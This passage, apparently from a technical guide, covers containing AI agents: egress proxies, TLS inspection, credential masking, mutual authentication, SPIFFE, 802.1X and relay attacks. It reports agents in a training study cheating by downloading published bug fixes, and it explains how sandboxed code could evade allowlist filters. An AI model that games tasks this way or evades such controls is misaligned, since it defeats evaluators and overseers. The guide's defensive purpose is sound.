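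The DNS server filters traffic by domain name by not looking up unlisted names. This also restricts DNS itself as a channel, which matters because the control that failed at OpenAI in September 2026 was a DNS service. However, a program that already has an IP address can skip the lookup. Some firewalls therefore allow connections only to addresses that DNS has returned for approved names, although this may also allow access to unrelated sites that share those addresses.

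A TLS connection begins with a message that usually includes the server's name in readable form, so that a machine hosting many sites can choose the right certificate. Vercel's firewall compares this name with the allowlist, checks the address separately and normally passes the rest of the connection through without decrypting it. The weakness is that the sandboxed program supplies the name. Claude Code's default proxy also relies on a name that the program supplies, and Anthropic warns that sandboxed code may be able to use this to reach hosts outside the allowlist.

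The proxy needs the full request to tell whether an agent is reading a project's page or uploading a file to the project, so it has to decrypt encrypted requests.

### Why the proxy needs its own certificate

TLS is designed to stop an intermediary such as the proxy from reading a connection. The proxy has no certificate for the weather service's name, and no public authority should issue one to it.

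The operator therefore creates a private certificate authority and adds it to the authorities that programs in the sandbox trust. When the weather tool opens a connection, the proxy creates a certificate for the weather service's name, signs it with the private authority's key and completes the TLS handshake. It then decrypts the request and checks it against the policy. If the request passes, the proxy opens a second TLS connection to the real service and forwards the request. The tool can no longer check the real service's certificate, so the proxy must check it instead.

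Some programs reject the certificates that an inspecting proxy issues. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes sandboxes for training agents, says the developers had to install their certificate authority in several places because some programming languages keep their own list of trusted authorities. Programs that accept only one particular certificate for a site, a practice known as certificate pinning, cannot work through an inspecting proxy at all.

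The proxy also becomes a valuable target. An intruder who controlled it could read every decrypted request, alter the replies and switch off the policy. Someone who stole only the private authority's key could impersonate any website to the sandboxes that trust that authority, if they could also intercept the traffic.

To limit the damage from a compromise, Vercel creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, discards it when the sandbox stops, and decrypts only the connections whose rules require it. *Airlock* (2026) checks outbound traffic in a protected virtual machine, and the host computer cannot read or alter what the AI system's machine sends there. Each new encrypted connection is held until it is recorded in an append-only log, so an intruder cannot erase earlier entries.

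*Connection Escrow* (2026) avoids decryption by copying outgoing data just before the agent's software encrypts it. A probe attached to the encryption function makes the copy, so the proxy needs no certificate. If the copy does not arrive in time, the system refuses the request. But different encryption libraries may need different probes. A language model also has to review each piece of data the program sends, which is likely to be too slow for a busy connection.

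### Adding credentials at the proxy

Many online services identify a customer by an API key, a secret string that the customer's software sends with each request. The key works for anyone who has it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that an agent holding such a key can use it and reveal it. If a hijacked agent sends the key to a stranger, the stranger can keep using it long after the sandbox has stopped.

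An inspecting proxy can keep the key out of the sandbox. The agent sends its request with a placeholder or no key. The proxy checks the destination, path and method, inserts the real key, and sends the request to the service over its own encrypted connection. It then passes the reply back to the agent.

Claude Code offers this as an option called masking. If someone forgets to turn on decryption, the placeholder reaches the service unchanged and the login fails, but the key is not exposed. A less cautious default inserts the key in requests to every host on the allowlist unless the user specifies which hosts should receive it. Some requests to Amazon's cloud carry a signature computed from their contents, so the proxy has to sign them again with the real key. It can't do this for certain streaming uploads, so those uploads fail.

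Linking a key to a domain may still be too broad, because a large code host keeps many customers' projects under one domain. *Aegis OS* therefore checks the path and looks for secrets in the contents before inserting the key. The web version of Claude Code uses a separate proxy for git, the program that copies code to and from such hosts, according to InfoQ (2025).

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a small test of one such system, in which all 16 checks gave the expected result. The testers found no secrets in the sandbox's 20 environment variables (settings that programs can read) or in 12 places where software often stores credentials, yet code without a key received an authenticated reply from GitHub. The results show that the mechanism works as designed, but 16 checks provide little evidence of how well it would resist a determined attacker.

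A hijacked agent can still misuse a hidden key during the task, because the proxy adds the key to any request that the policy permits. The operator should therefore also use a key with few permissions.

### A five-line policy

Suppose a company tests whether an agent can write a forecasting program. The agent needs software packages and weather data, and it has to report problems on the company's page at a code host. A finished version of the program is already in the public package registry, where the agent could copy it. The operator writes these rules, and the first one that matches a request decides it:

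1. Deny every request to the package registry under /forecast-app/.
2. Allow GET requests to the package registry.
3. Allow GET requests to the weather service under /forecasts/.
4. Allow POST requests to the code host at /company/forecast-app/issues, and add the company's key.
5. Deny everything else.

| Request | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GET /charts/ from the package registry | Allow | Rule 2 permits downloads |
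| GET /forecast-app/ from the package registry | Deny | Rule 1 matches before rule 2 |
| GET /forecasts/oslo from the weather service | Allow | Rule 3 permits reading forecasts |
| POST to /forecasts/oslo at the weather service | Deny | Rule 3 covers only GET, so rule 5 applies |
| POST to /company/forecast-app/issues at the code host | Allow | Rule 4 matches, and the proxy adds the key |
| POST to /stranger/notes/issues at the code host | Deny | The path belongs to another account, so rule 5 applies |

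All six requests go to approved hosts, so a filter that read only the server name would have let them all through. Reversing rules 1 and 2 would also have let the agent download the finished program. The policy still has gaps, because rule 4 would let the agent send confidential text in a problem report.

### Changing the policy during a task

Agents often need wider access at the start of a task than later. Codex, for example, gives its setup scripts full internet access and by default removes it before the agent takes over. If the proxy checks a connection only when it opens, a program could keep using a connection opened during setup even after the rules change.

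In the Avalon-M1 system, the environment switches to the agent's policy before the agent's first command. The proxy closes every connection opened under the old policy, including any still waiting for a reply, and checks every new request against the new rules. The software that requested the change receives confirmation only after the switch is complete, so it can hold the agent back until then. If the change fails, the safest response is to refuse all traffic. Programs and files from the setup stage stay in the sandbox, so the operator should use only trusted setup scripts.

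Temporary access should end automatically. In one of Claude Code's modes, the agent can include a list of extra hosts with a command, and a separate model reviews both. If the model approves, only that command gets access to the extra hosts, and the access ends when the command finishes. An administrator can lock the allowlist so that Claude Code refuses such lists.

### Three implementations

Zarov and colleagues added separate rules for each sandbox to their egress proxy because their agents were cheating. They were training a model to work as a team of up to nine agents, and some tasks involved fixing bugs in public software when the fixes were already online. The researchers removed the fixes from the local copies, but in one audit, agents in 24 of 66 sessions had downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The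 researchers could not disconnect every sandbox because some tasks needed the network to copy projects and install packages.

The agents have administrator rights inside the sandbox, so the researchers trust nothing there. They enforce the rules through a proxy outside it and through the network policy of Kubernetes, the software that manages the machines. The proxy decrypts each request and checks it against the sandbox's ordered list of rules on host, path and method, then against ready-made rules for common package registries. It refuses any request that no rule covers.

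The researchers also found that the registries could supply answers. The public registry for the Go programming language offers later versions of a project and copies under other owners' names. In the Go tasks, rules that deny the project and its copies come before the rules that allow the registry. The audit figures show why the researchers needed the new rules, but not how much the rules reduced cheating.

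*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much security restrictions hinder coding agents. The researchers gave 12 agents 89 tasks, three times each, with and without a strict security policy. The policy allowed 205 domains, adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web, plus the agent's own model provider. A firewall rule forced the agent's traffic through a proxy that only an administrator could change. The researchers tested the restrictions before each run and discarded the run if the tests failed.

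The researchers did not tailor the allowlist to the tasks. The official solutions to 36 tasks needed the network and used 30 domains, only nine of which were on the allowlist. Even so, the allowlist alone made only one task impossible, because an approved host offered an equivalent file for everything else.

Under the full policy, each agent's success rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. The allowlist accounts for only part of this, because the policy also made most of the filesystem read-only and removed administrator rights. On the 82 tasks that remained possible, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when the agents lost only administrator rights, and to 65.1% under the full policy. The allowlist and the other added restrictions together therefore reduced average success on these tasks by less than two further percentage points.

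The agents still repeatedly tried to reach destinations outside the allowlist. Of the 2,051 runs with complete records, 500 had at least one refused connection, and those runs averaged 10.5 refusals. In a closer study of two tasks, the typical cost of a run roughly tripled, almost always because the agent spent time building or finding a substitute for something the policy had blocked. An operator could avoid some of this cost by putting the necessary packages in the sandbox beforehand. The study did not test whether the policy would stop an attacker.

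*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, where a leak could expose patients' records. Each type of agent has its own short allowlist. Research agents can reach their model provider, GitHub and a project-management service, while operations agents can reach the model provider and two messaging services. A separate program beside each agent holds the API keys and adds them to requests. It also limits the size and frequency of the agent's requests.

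An audit in March 2026 showed why the company wanted to move the keys. One agent's startup file contained 12 of them, and every program on the machine could read other files that held credentials. The company fixed the four most serious problems the day it found them. Six of the nine machines had nothing worse than minor problems.

Maiti presents the design as deployed, but the paper's history of the machines lists the allowlists and the key-holding programs as the target of a migration. During the 90 days that the paper covers, the machines went from unrestricted outbound traffic to DNS filtering, so the audit provides little evidence of how well the new design works. Maiti estimates that the new sandbox adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection, which is negligible when the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Keeping the allowlists accurate may be a bigger problem,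 because Kubernetes applies the rules to IP addresses, and the addresses of large services change.

The design also lets the agent that audits the other machines contact the cloud metadata service, which Davidovich and colleagues block for every agent. Maiti acknowledges that this agent is the most valuable target in the fleet.

### When an approved destination serves other people

All three designs approve services that store or forward material for others, such as code hosts and messaging services. Some services also fetch pages or run programs for their customers, so approving one address may give access to many others that the operator never considered. The proxy's log would show only the approved address. Davidovich and colleagues' list includes entire domains of large cloud companies, which rent storage and computers to the public under those domains. Anthropic warns that approving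 a broad domain such as GitHub's can create a way to leak data.

The most complete defence is to replace the outside service with an internal one. The Beam developers can send package requests to an internal mirror or fixed snapshot of the registry. The agent then has no contact with the public registry, provided the mirror does not fetch missing packages on request. The operator must pay for storage and maintenance, and the agent may have to work with older packages.

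If the task needs the real service, the operator can approve only one storage folder or one project. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to enforce this, and someone must understand how the service arranges its paths and notice when they change. The proxy can also replace the agent's credentials with the company's own, which stops the agent from logging in to an account the company doesn't control. This does not help if the service accepts uploads without a login, or if the company's own account can share files publicly. The operator should also turn off public sharing in the account settings.

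Codex can limit an agent to GET and two related methods that normally only read. This prevents most uploads, but also prevents the agent from submitting legitimate work. A read request still sends its path and any search terms to the service, so a small amount of data can leave.

A proxy can also examine what the agent sends and receives. Tuttle suggests removing sensitive fields from outgoing requests and scanning packages before they reach the sandbox. Scanning adds delay, sometimes blocks harmless files, and can miss confidential data that has been compressed or encrypted.

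Podala Narasimha recommends dividing the work so that no session combines untrusted material, sensitive data and outside communication without human approval. For example, an agent that reads public web pages would have no access to customer records. A second agent could work on the records without an internet connection, using a short summary that a person has checked. This limits the harm if an approved service turns out to relay data elsewhere, but it slows the work. Some tasks, such as using a customer's records to answer their email, need all three in one session, so someone has to approve the reply before it goes out.

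## Verifying the other end with challenge-response authentication

An egress policy limits which destinations an agent may contact, but it doesn't verify that the machine that responds is the one the operator approved. The operator can check this with challenge-response authentication, in which one end proves its identity by answering a fresh, unpredictable question that only the holder of a secret key can answer. TLS and most other protocols for secure connections between machines use it.

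### Why an address, a name or a password is not enough

Suppose a company's agent reads customer records from a server on the internal network. If the server identifies the agent only by its IP address, an attacker can forge requests, because the sender writes that address into each message and the basic internet protocol doesn't check it. The forger usually doesn't see the replies, because the network delivers them to the real address, but a single forged message may be enough to delete a record. An intruder on the same local network can often take over the address and get the replies too.

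Names have a similar weakness. Anyone who controls the DNS server, or can alter its replies, can send the agent to a different machine.

Passwords and API keys are secret, but the agent has to reveal them to use them. An impostor who poses as the records server once can collect the password or key and use it until someone changes it, which is why NIST classes passwords as not phishing-resistant. Scrambling the secret before sending it does not help if the result is the same every time, because the impostor can record the scrambled version and replay it.

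### Building the protocol from a shared key

Suppose instead that the agent and the records server share a secret key k. When the agent connects, the server sends it a nonce N, a value used only once. The agent returns the message authentication code t = MAC(k, N), which the server checks. The key never crosses the network, and a recorded answer is useless later because the next challenge will contain a different nonce.

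The agent also needs to verify the server, so it sends a challenge of its own. This allows a reflection attack if both machines accept connections, for instance because the server sometimes notifies the agent of a changed record. When the agent connects, an intruder intercepts the connection and receives the agent's challenge N. The intruder can't answer it, so it opens a second connection to the agent, poses as the records server and sends N as its own challenge. The agent returns MAC(k, N), which the intruder sends back over the first connection. The agent then accepts its own answer as proof that it has reached the server.

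Adding both names to the MAC input stops this. If the tag is MAC(k, answerer, challenger, N), the agent's own answer is computed over "agent, server", while a genuine answer from the server is computed over "server, agent".

Names also matter when more than two machines share a key. *Guidance for External Pre-Shared Key (PSK) Usage in TLS* (Housley, Hoyland and colleagues, 2022) describes how an outsider can redirect a connection from one group member to another. For example, suppose the records server and a test copy of it share a key. If the agent orders the test copy to delete all its records, an outsider could redirect that order to the real server. With names in the tag, the agent would notice that the wrong machine had answered. Names don't protect against the group's own members, since anyone who holds the key can put any name in a tag.

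Even experienced designers can overlook this. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, can use a shared key instead of certificates. In *Selfie* (2019), Drucker and Gueron showed that an attacker could reflect such a connection back to the machine that opened it, if that machine also acted as a server. They demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of TLS. Existing security proofs had not ruled it out because they did not cover a machine that uses the same key as both client and server.

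The tag must also record the connection's direction, meaning whether the answerer opened the connection or received it. Otherwise, an intruder can connect to the records server, claim to be the agent, and receive a challenge. The intruder then connects to the agent, poses as the server sending a notification, and passes on the challenge. The agent's answer contains the right names in the right order, so the intruder can use it to log in to the server. If the tag includes the direction, an answer the agent gives on an incoming connection is not valid for an outgoing one.

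An intruder can still wait until the agent connects and then place itself between the agent and the server. It sets up a separate encrypted connection with each, forwards the challenge and the answer, and then sends its own orders over the connection that the server has just approved. To prevent this, each end includes in the tag's input a hash T of all the messages that set up the connection, including the values from which the two ends derive their encryption keys. The intruder needs different keys on each side to read or change the traffic, so the agent and the server compute different values of T and the tag fails verification. If the intruder forwards the setup messages unchanged, T matches, but the intruder doesn't have the keys and can only delay or drop the traffic. Other kinds of relay attack remain possible.

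The complete exchange takes three messages:

1. The agent sends its name and a nonce N₁.
2. The server sends a nonce N₂ and the tag MAC(k, "server", server, agent, N₁, N₂, T).
3. The agent checks that tag and sends MAC(k, "client", agent, server, N₁, N₂, T), which the server checks.

The fields need clear boundaries, because otherwise "agent1" followed by "23" would produce the same tag as "agent12" followed by "3". The exchange authenticates only the start of the connection. After that, the two ends protect each message with the connection's own keys and a sequence number, so an intruder cannot insert, repeat or reorder messages.

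### How long the nonce and the key should be

Random nonces can repeat, and repeats occur sooner than most people expect. Among n challenges there are about n²/2 pairs, and the two nonces in any pair match with probability 1/2^b, where b is the number of bits in each nonce. The chance of at least one repeat is therefore about n²/2^(b+1) when that number is small, and about 1 − e^(−n²/2^(b+1)) in general.

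With 32-bit random challenges, the chance of a repeat reaches one half at n = √(2 ln 2 × 2³²), or about 77,000 challenges. An agent that opens one connection per second would issue that many in less than a day. With 128 bits, the chance of any repeat in 2⁴⁰ sessions is about 2⁸⁰/2¹²⁹ = 2⁻⁴⁹, or one in 560 trillion. At a thousand connections per second, 2⁴⁰ sessions would take about 35 years.

A repeated challenge helps only an attacker who has recorded the earlier answer. With the simple tag MAC(k, N) and 32-bit nonces, an eavesdropper with 77,000 recorded answers would have about one chance in 56,000 of knowing the answer to the next challenge. But the attacker can keep reconnecting until a recorded challenge appears, which would take about an hour and a half on average at ten attempts per second.

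These figures assume that the nonces are random. A counter never repeats, but it is predictable. If only the agent has to prove its identity, an impostor could pose as the server today, ask for the answers to next week's challenges and save them to use later. Sandboxes started from the same saved copy of a machine's memory may also produce the same "random" nonces unless something refreshes their random number generators. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, recommends using an existing secure generator, such as the operating system's, rather than writing a new one.

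The key must also be long. An eavesdropper who records one challenge and its answer can try keys on their own computer until one produces the recorded answer. At a billion guesses per second, they would find a key derived from one of a billion common passwords within about a second, while trying every 128-bit key would take about 10²² years. Housley and colleagues require shared keys in TLS to be at least 128 bits long, and recommend deriving them from at least that much randomness.

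### Two attacks on Needham and Schroeder's protocols

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published some of the earliest network authentication protocols in 1978. Both attacks below exploit something the messages leave out, and neither requires breaking the encryption.

In the shared-key protocol, a trusted server creates a new session key for machines A and B. It sends A the key, along with a sealed copy that only B can open. A forwards the sealed copy to B, and B tests A by sending a nonce encrypted with the session key. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin describe an attack on this protocol that Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco published in 1981. The attacker records a session, later obtains its key, then sends B the old sealed copy and answers B's challenge with the old key. Because B's nonce is new, the answer proves that the other end knows the session key now, but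 not that the key is new. The slides recommend timestamps as a remedy. *Attacking Authentication Protocols*, a survey of such weaknesses, treats this protocol as the classic example of replay.

The public-key protocol lasted longer before Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, found a flaw. In this protocol anyone can encrypt a message with B's public key, but only B can decrypt it, using the private key. Once A and B have each other's public keys, they authenticate in three steps:

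1. A sends B its name and a nonce N₁, encrypted for B.
2. B returns N₁ and its own nonce N₂, encrypted for A.
3. A returns N₂, encrypted for B.

Only B could have read N₁, and only A could have read N₂, so each end seems to have proved its identity. Lowe showed that a dishonest user, I, can impersonate A to B when A starts an ordinary session with I. I decrypts A's first message, encrypts the contents for B and sends them on. B replies with N₁ and N₂, encrypted for A. I can't read this reply, but forwards it to A, who accepts it because it contains the N₁ that A expected back from I. A then returns N₂ encrypted for I. I decrypts it, encrypts it for B and sends it on, and B accepts I as A. Lowe pointed out that if B were a bank, I could order a transfer from A's account to its own.

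The flaw is that B's reply doesn't show who wrote it, so the attack works even though no one stole a key and A followed the protocol. Lowe's fix was to add B's name to that message. A, expecting a reply from I, would then see B's name and stop. Lowe conjectured that the corrected protocol was safe but did not prove it in that paper.

The attack matters for AI agents because they routinely connect to services that their operators do not control. If an agent logs in to a dishonest tool server, the login should not let that server log in elsewhere as the agent.

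### Mutual authentication in TLS 1.3

A public-key version of the protocol replaces the message authentication codes with digital signatures over the same fields, so the records server stores no secret that an intruder could use to impersonate the agent.

TLS 1.3 combines this with certificates. Rescorla's 2026 specification, which replaces the original from 2018 but keeps the version number, describes what happens when both ends present one:

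1. The agent sends a 32-byte random nonce and a fresh public value for creating encryption keys.
2. The server replies with its own nonce and public value. Each end combines its private value with the other's public one to get the same secret. They encrypt everything after this point.
3. The server requests a certificate from the agent and sends its own. It signs a hash of all the messages so far, then sends a message authentication code over the same messages and the signature.
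4. The agent checks that an authority it trusts issued the certificate, that the certificate names the records server, and that the signature and the code are correct. It then sends its own certificate, signature and code.
5. The server makes the corresponding checks and looks up the agent's name in its list of permitted clients.

The nonces and fresh public values in the hash make each signature specific to one connection. The signed text also includes a label that differs between client and server, which shows which side signed. By the time the agent signs, the hash also includes the server's certificate, which defeats Lowe's attack. If the agent connects to a dishonest tool server, its signature covers that server's certificate, so the records server will reject the signature if the tool server forwards it.

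For the same reason, mutual TLS does not work through a proxy that decrypts traffic. The agent's signature covers the proxy's substitute certificate, so the proxy can't pass that signature on to the records server. The operator either exempts the connection from decryption or gives the proxy its own client certificate, but then the records server authenticates the proxy rather than the agent.

An intruder who steals the agent's private key can impersonate the agent to servers, but not servers to the agent. They also can't decrypt past connections they recorded, provided both ends deleted the temporary keys.

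If the client sends an empty certificate message, the standard lets the server continue without authenticating the client, so the operator should configure the server to refuse the connection. The server may also send data before checking the client's certificate, and that data goes to an unverified machine.

A TLS option called early data lets a returning client send its first request before the server has replied with a fresh nonce. An attacker may be able to record and replay that request, so an order to pay an invoice could go through twice. Rescorla requires software to leave the option off unless an application enables it. Operators should not use it for an agent's orders.

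TLS also lets each application decide which names to accept. A server that accepts any certificate from the company's authority lets in every machine in the company, including a sandbox that runs untrusted code.

### Who issues the certificates

For machines on an internal network, a company usually runs its own certificate authority and installs that authority's public key on each machine. Deciding which program should get which certificate is difficult, especially when the company starts and stops thousands of programs a day. If each program has to present a password to get its first certificate, the company still has to get the right password to each program.

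SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for giving identities to programs, which it calls workloads. Each identity combines a trust domain, such as a company or one of its laboratories, with a path such as /billing/payments. The workload proves its identity with a certificate or a signed token. SPIFFE recommends certificates wherever possible, because anyone who intercepts a token can replay it. Tokens are mainly for cases where a proxy or load balancer between two workloads prevents direct mutual TLS.

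The standard's main implementation is SPIRE, which consists of a central server and a small program, the SPIRE agent, on every machine. (The SPIRE agent is ordinary software, not an AI system.) *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) describes how a payments program gets its certificate. The SPIRE agent first proves to the central server which machine it is on, for instance by presenting an identity document from the cloud provider. The server replies with a list of the identities that programs on that machine may have, and the conditions for each.

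When the payments program starts, it requests an identity from the SPIRE agent. It doesn't need a password, because the agent uses the operating system and Kubernetes to identify the calling program. The conditions for receiving an identity might specify a group of machines, a Kubernetes account and the exact software image. If they all match, the agent creates a key pair, has the central server sign a certificate, and gives both to the program. The private key never leaves the machine. Certificates last one hour by default, and SPIRE replaces them automatically before they expire.

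As *AI Identity* (2026) points out, another program on the same machine therefore can't get the payments identity just by asking for it. But SPIFFE assumes the operator has isolated the programs well enough to stop one from stealing another's key after SPIRE has issued it. On a machine that runs code written by an AI system, that assumption depends on the sandbox. Podala Narasimha's design therefore gives each AI agent and each class of tool server its own identity, but gives no credentials to the sandboxes that run generated code. It also uses mutual TLS between the agents, the gateway and the tool servers. RAND's short guide *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* also calls for mutual TLS on links between a model and its tools. Neither source measures how much this improves security.

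According to *AIP* (2026), Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE in production, and *AI Identity* reports that the payments company Block uses it with related standards for AI agents. This suggests that the approach is practical at scale. However, it requires running extra servers and a certificate authority, which may be too much for a company with only three or four agents.

A workload certificate leaves much about an AI agent unverified. *InterSAGE* (2026) notes that TLS does not show the recipient who built an agent, what code it runs or who authorised its use. SPIRE can partly verify the code by requiring a particular software image before it issues a certificate. But two agents with the same image can have very different prompts, and a hijacked agent keeps its valid certificate. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) stresses that SPIFFE handles only authentication, so the records server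 still needs its own rules about what each identity may do.

Some agent protocols let an agent state its identity without proving it. In Agent2Agent, an open standard that Google introduced in 2025, an agent publishes a card listing its identity, skills and how to log in to it. According to *A2ABreak* (2026), agents write these cards themselves and signing them is optional. Authentication also covers only one hop at a time, so if a request passes through an intermediary, mutual TLS can verify the intermediary but not the agent behind it.

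### Authenticating a machine at the network port

All the methods so far start after a machine has joined the network. Under the IEEE 802.1X standard, the network checks the machine earlier, when it connects to a network socket or Wi-Fi access point. The standard's purpose is to restrict network ports to authenticated and authorised devices (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2021).

When a technician plugs in a new server, the network switch at first lets through only login messages. It relays these between the new machine and an authentication server using the Extensible Authentication Protocol (EAP). In the certificate version, EAP-TLS, the new machine and the authentication server run a TLS handshake inside the EAP messages. If the handshake succeeds, the authentication server signals the switch to open the port to ordinary traffic.

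*EAP-TLS 1.3*, by Preuß Mattsson and Sethi, sets stricter rules than TLS does in general. The authentication server must present a certificate and should require one from the connecting machine. Each end must check whether the other's certificate has been revoked. The standard forbids early data and allows shared keys only for resuming an earlier session.

802.1X on its own checks the machine only at the start. An intruder with access to the cable could insert a small device between an approved server and the switch, wait for the server to log in, and then send traffic through the open port. A challenge-response protocol that isn't bound to the connection has the same weakness, and the remedy is similar. A companion standard, MACsec, uses keys from the login to encrypt and authenticate all traffic on the cable, so the switch rejects anything the inserted device adds.

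Many printers, cameras and older management controllers don't support 802.1X. Administrators often exempt them by hardware address, a number that identifies the network chip. But an attacker can give a laptop the same number, so operators of a restricted cluster should put such devices on a separate network or do without them. 802.1X also has no effect on links that bypass the switch, such as a mobile phone connection.

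### Choices for the builder

Shared keys suit a small number of fixed links, particularly on devices with little computing power. They also resist attacks by future quantum computers, which could break some public-key methods. But Housley and colleagues point out that the security of a shared key in TLS depends on exactly one client and one server knowing it and never switching roles. In a cluster of 40 servers where any machine may contact any other, following this rule would require 40 × 39 = 1,560 keys. If all the servers shared one key instead, an intruder on any of them could impersonate the rest, and removing one server would mean replacing the key on the other 39. Certificates are the better choice for most AI clusters because each server needs only one key pair and the authority's public key. The authority's private key needs the strongest protection, because anyone who stole it could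 impersonate every machine.

A certificate's lifetime limits both how long a thief can use a stolen key and how long the system can run without its certificate authority. Suppose 400 programs use one-hour certificates and replace them after 30 minutes. The authority then signs a new certificate every 4.5 seconds on average, and an outage of more than half an hour starts to disconnect programs. With 24-hour certificates replaced after 12 hours, staff have at least 12 hours to repair the authority, but a stolen key may work for a day. An hour is reasonable for agents that run untrusted code, if the company can keep the authority running. Physical servers change less often and could have longer-lived certificates. Short lifetimes also require accurate clocks, because a ten-minute error is a sixth of a one-hour certificate's life.

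An operator who discovers a theft can have the certificate revoked before it expires. The authority can publish a list of revoked certificates, or a server can attach a recent signed statement from the authority that its certificate is still valid. Revocation alone doesn't close existing connections, because TLS normally checks certificates only when a connection opens. TLS servers may also issue tickets that let a client reconnect for up to seven days without presenting its certificate again. Rescorla recommends limiting the total time a client can keep renewing access this way. To remove a compromised agent, the operator therefore has to stop issuing certificates to it, revoke the current one, close its connections and cancel its tickets.

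The builder should also decide in advance what happens when an authentication service fails. SPIRE can run several central servers with a shared database, and its agents keep copies of current certificates, so brief failures may go unnoticed. For longer failures, the builder has to choose between refusing connections that can't be authenticated, which favors security, and allowing them, which favors availability.

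| Failure | Sensible response | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The authority is down but certificates are still valid | Continue, and alert staff | No new programs can join |
| Certificates have expired | Refuse connections and pause the agents' tasks | Work stops until staff repair the authority |
| Revocation status is unavailable | Refuse access to weights and customer records; allow low-risk links that use one-hour certificates | A stolen key may work on those links for up to an hour |
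| The 802.1X server is down | Keep approved ports open until their next login is due; refuse new machines | Staff can't replace a broken server |

The system should not fall back to passwords or IP addresses in any of these cases. An attacker who knew about such a fallback could overload the authentication service and then use the weaker method.

Administrators need a way to get in and make repairs that doesn't depend on the failed service. A company might keep two hardware keys in separate safes, set up the central servers to accept them without contacting any other machine, and require two people to use them together. Staff should practise this before an emergency, since a restart may depend on the failed service in ways nobody has noticed. For example, the certificate authority's private key may be on an encrypted disk whose password is in a system that requires a certificate to log in.

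## Relays, stolen keys and compromised machines

A correct answer to a fresh challenge proves that someone with access to the key answered after the verifier sent the challenge, but not where they are, what software they are running or what they intend. The answer could come from a thief in another country, from the right machine with altered software, or from a genuine agent hijacked through a web page. Timing the reply can put an upper limit on how far away the key is. Remote attestation, a signed report from a machine's hardware about which software it is running, can help verify the software, but no cryptographic protocol can verify intentions.

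### Relay attacks

In 1976 the mathematician John Conway described how a little girl could play two chess grandmasters at once by post without losing to both. She plays black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves into her game with the other. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so she ends up with one win and one loss, or with two draws.

In a relay attack on an authentication protocol, the attacker passes a challenge to the real key holder and returns the answer as their own. According to *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015), Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio pointed this out in 1987 and called it "mafia fraud". It became a practical threat much later, when contactless cards spread.

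Suppose an employee is in a café with a server room access card in their pocket. One attacker holds a card reader near the pocket, and another holds a transmitter against the reader at the server room door. The attackers relay the door reader's challenge to the card and send the card's correct response back. A longer cryptographic key would not stop them, because they never try to break it.

Including a connection's setup messages in the tag, as TLS does, protects an encrypted connection, but it does not protect a door that attackers open by relaying messages, because they only need the door to open. Relaying can also defeat a security key that is supposed to show that an administrator is at the console, or a check that an accelerator is still in a particular building.

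### Timing the reply

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, c, and nothing travels faster. If a reply arrives t seconds after the challenge, and the key holder needs at least p seconds to respond, the key holder can be at most c(t − p)/2 away. The division by two accounts for the return trip, so each nanosecond of round-trip time corresponds to 15 cm of distance. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) describes verifiers that average the time over several challenges and compare the average with a limit chosen for the application.

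The response time p causes most of the difficulty. A small chip may take hundreds of microseconds to compute a message authentication code, and an error of one microsecond in p shifts the calculated distance by 150 metres. Distance-bounding protocols therefore time only the exchange of single bits and do the slow cryptography before or after it.

Stefan Brands and David Chaum designed the first such protocol. *A Novel Demodulation Scheme for Secure and Reliable UWB Distance Bounding* (2020) divides it into three phases, which work as follows with 32 rounds:

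1. The key holder chooses 32 secret random bits and sends a commitment, a value that fixes the bits without revealing them.
2. The verifier sends 32 random bits, one at a time. The key holder answers 1 if the verifier's bit differs from the matching secret bit and 0 if it doesn't. The verifier times each answer.
3. The key holder reveals the secret bits and signs a record of all the challenges and answers, which the verifier checks.

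A distant attacker can't wait for the real key holder's answers, because they would arrive too late. The attacker could guess each answer, with an even chance of being right, or send the key holder guessed challenges in advance to learn the secret bits. But in the second case the key holder would sign the guessed challenges, and the signature would fail unless every guess was right. Either way, the chance of success is 2⁻³², or about one in 4.3 billion.

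Gerhard Hancke and Markus Kuhn later proposed a simpler protocol for contactless cards. The card and the reader use a shared key and fresh nonces to compute two lists of 32 bits. In each round, the reader's challenge specifies which list the card should answer from. The protocol has no final signature, so an attacker can query the card in advance without being caught. But the card answers only once per round, so the attacker learns a bit from only one of the lists. Half the time, the reader asks for that bit. Otherwise the attacker has to guess, and is right half the time. The attacker's chance of answering correctly is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 in each round and (3/4)³², or about one in 10,000, over all 32 rounds.

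This protocol needs 78 rounds to match the security of 32 rounds of Brands and Chaum's. However, it can tolerate radio noise, whereas a single garbled bit spoils the signature in the older design. Tolerating errors also makes it easier for an attacker to pass. If the reader accepts 30 correct answers out of 32, the attacker's chance rises to about one in 150.

Neither figure covers a dishonest key holder who helps the attacker. An employee could give both lists to an accomplice at the door, who could answer every challenge for that one session without learning the long-term key. *Shedding Light on RFID Distance Bounding Protocols and Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (2009) notes that the early protocols did not address this. An operator worried about insiders also needs a guard or a camera.

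On ordinary networks, timing gives only a rough estimate of a machine's distance. Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so one millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to about 100 km of fibre. Cables also take indirect routes, switches hold data in queues, and an operating system may take tens of microseconds to pass a message to a program. These delays can only make a machine seem farther away, so the verifier uses the shortest of many measurements.

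Suppose a server should be 20 km away and its fastest reply takes half a millisecond. It can be at most 50 km away if the messages travel by fibre, or 75 km if an attacker relays them by radio, which is faster. This rules out another continent but not another building in the same city.

### Keys that stay in hardware

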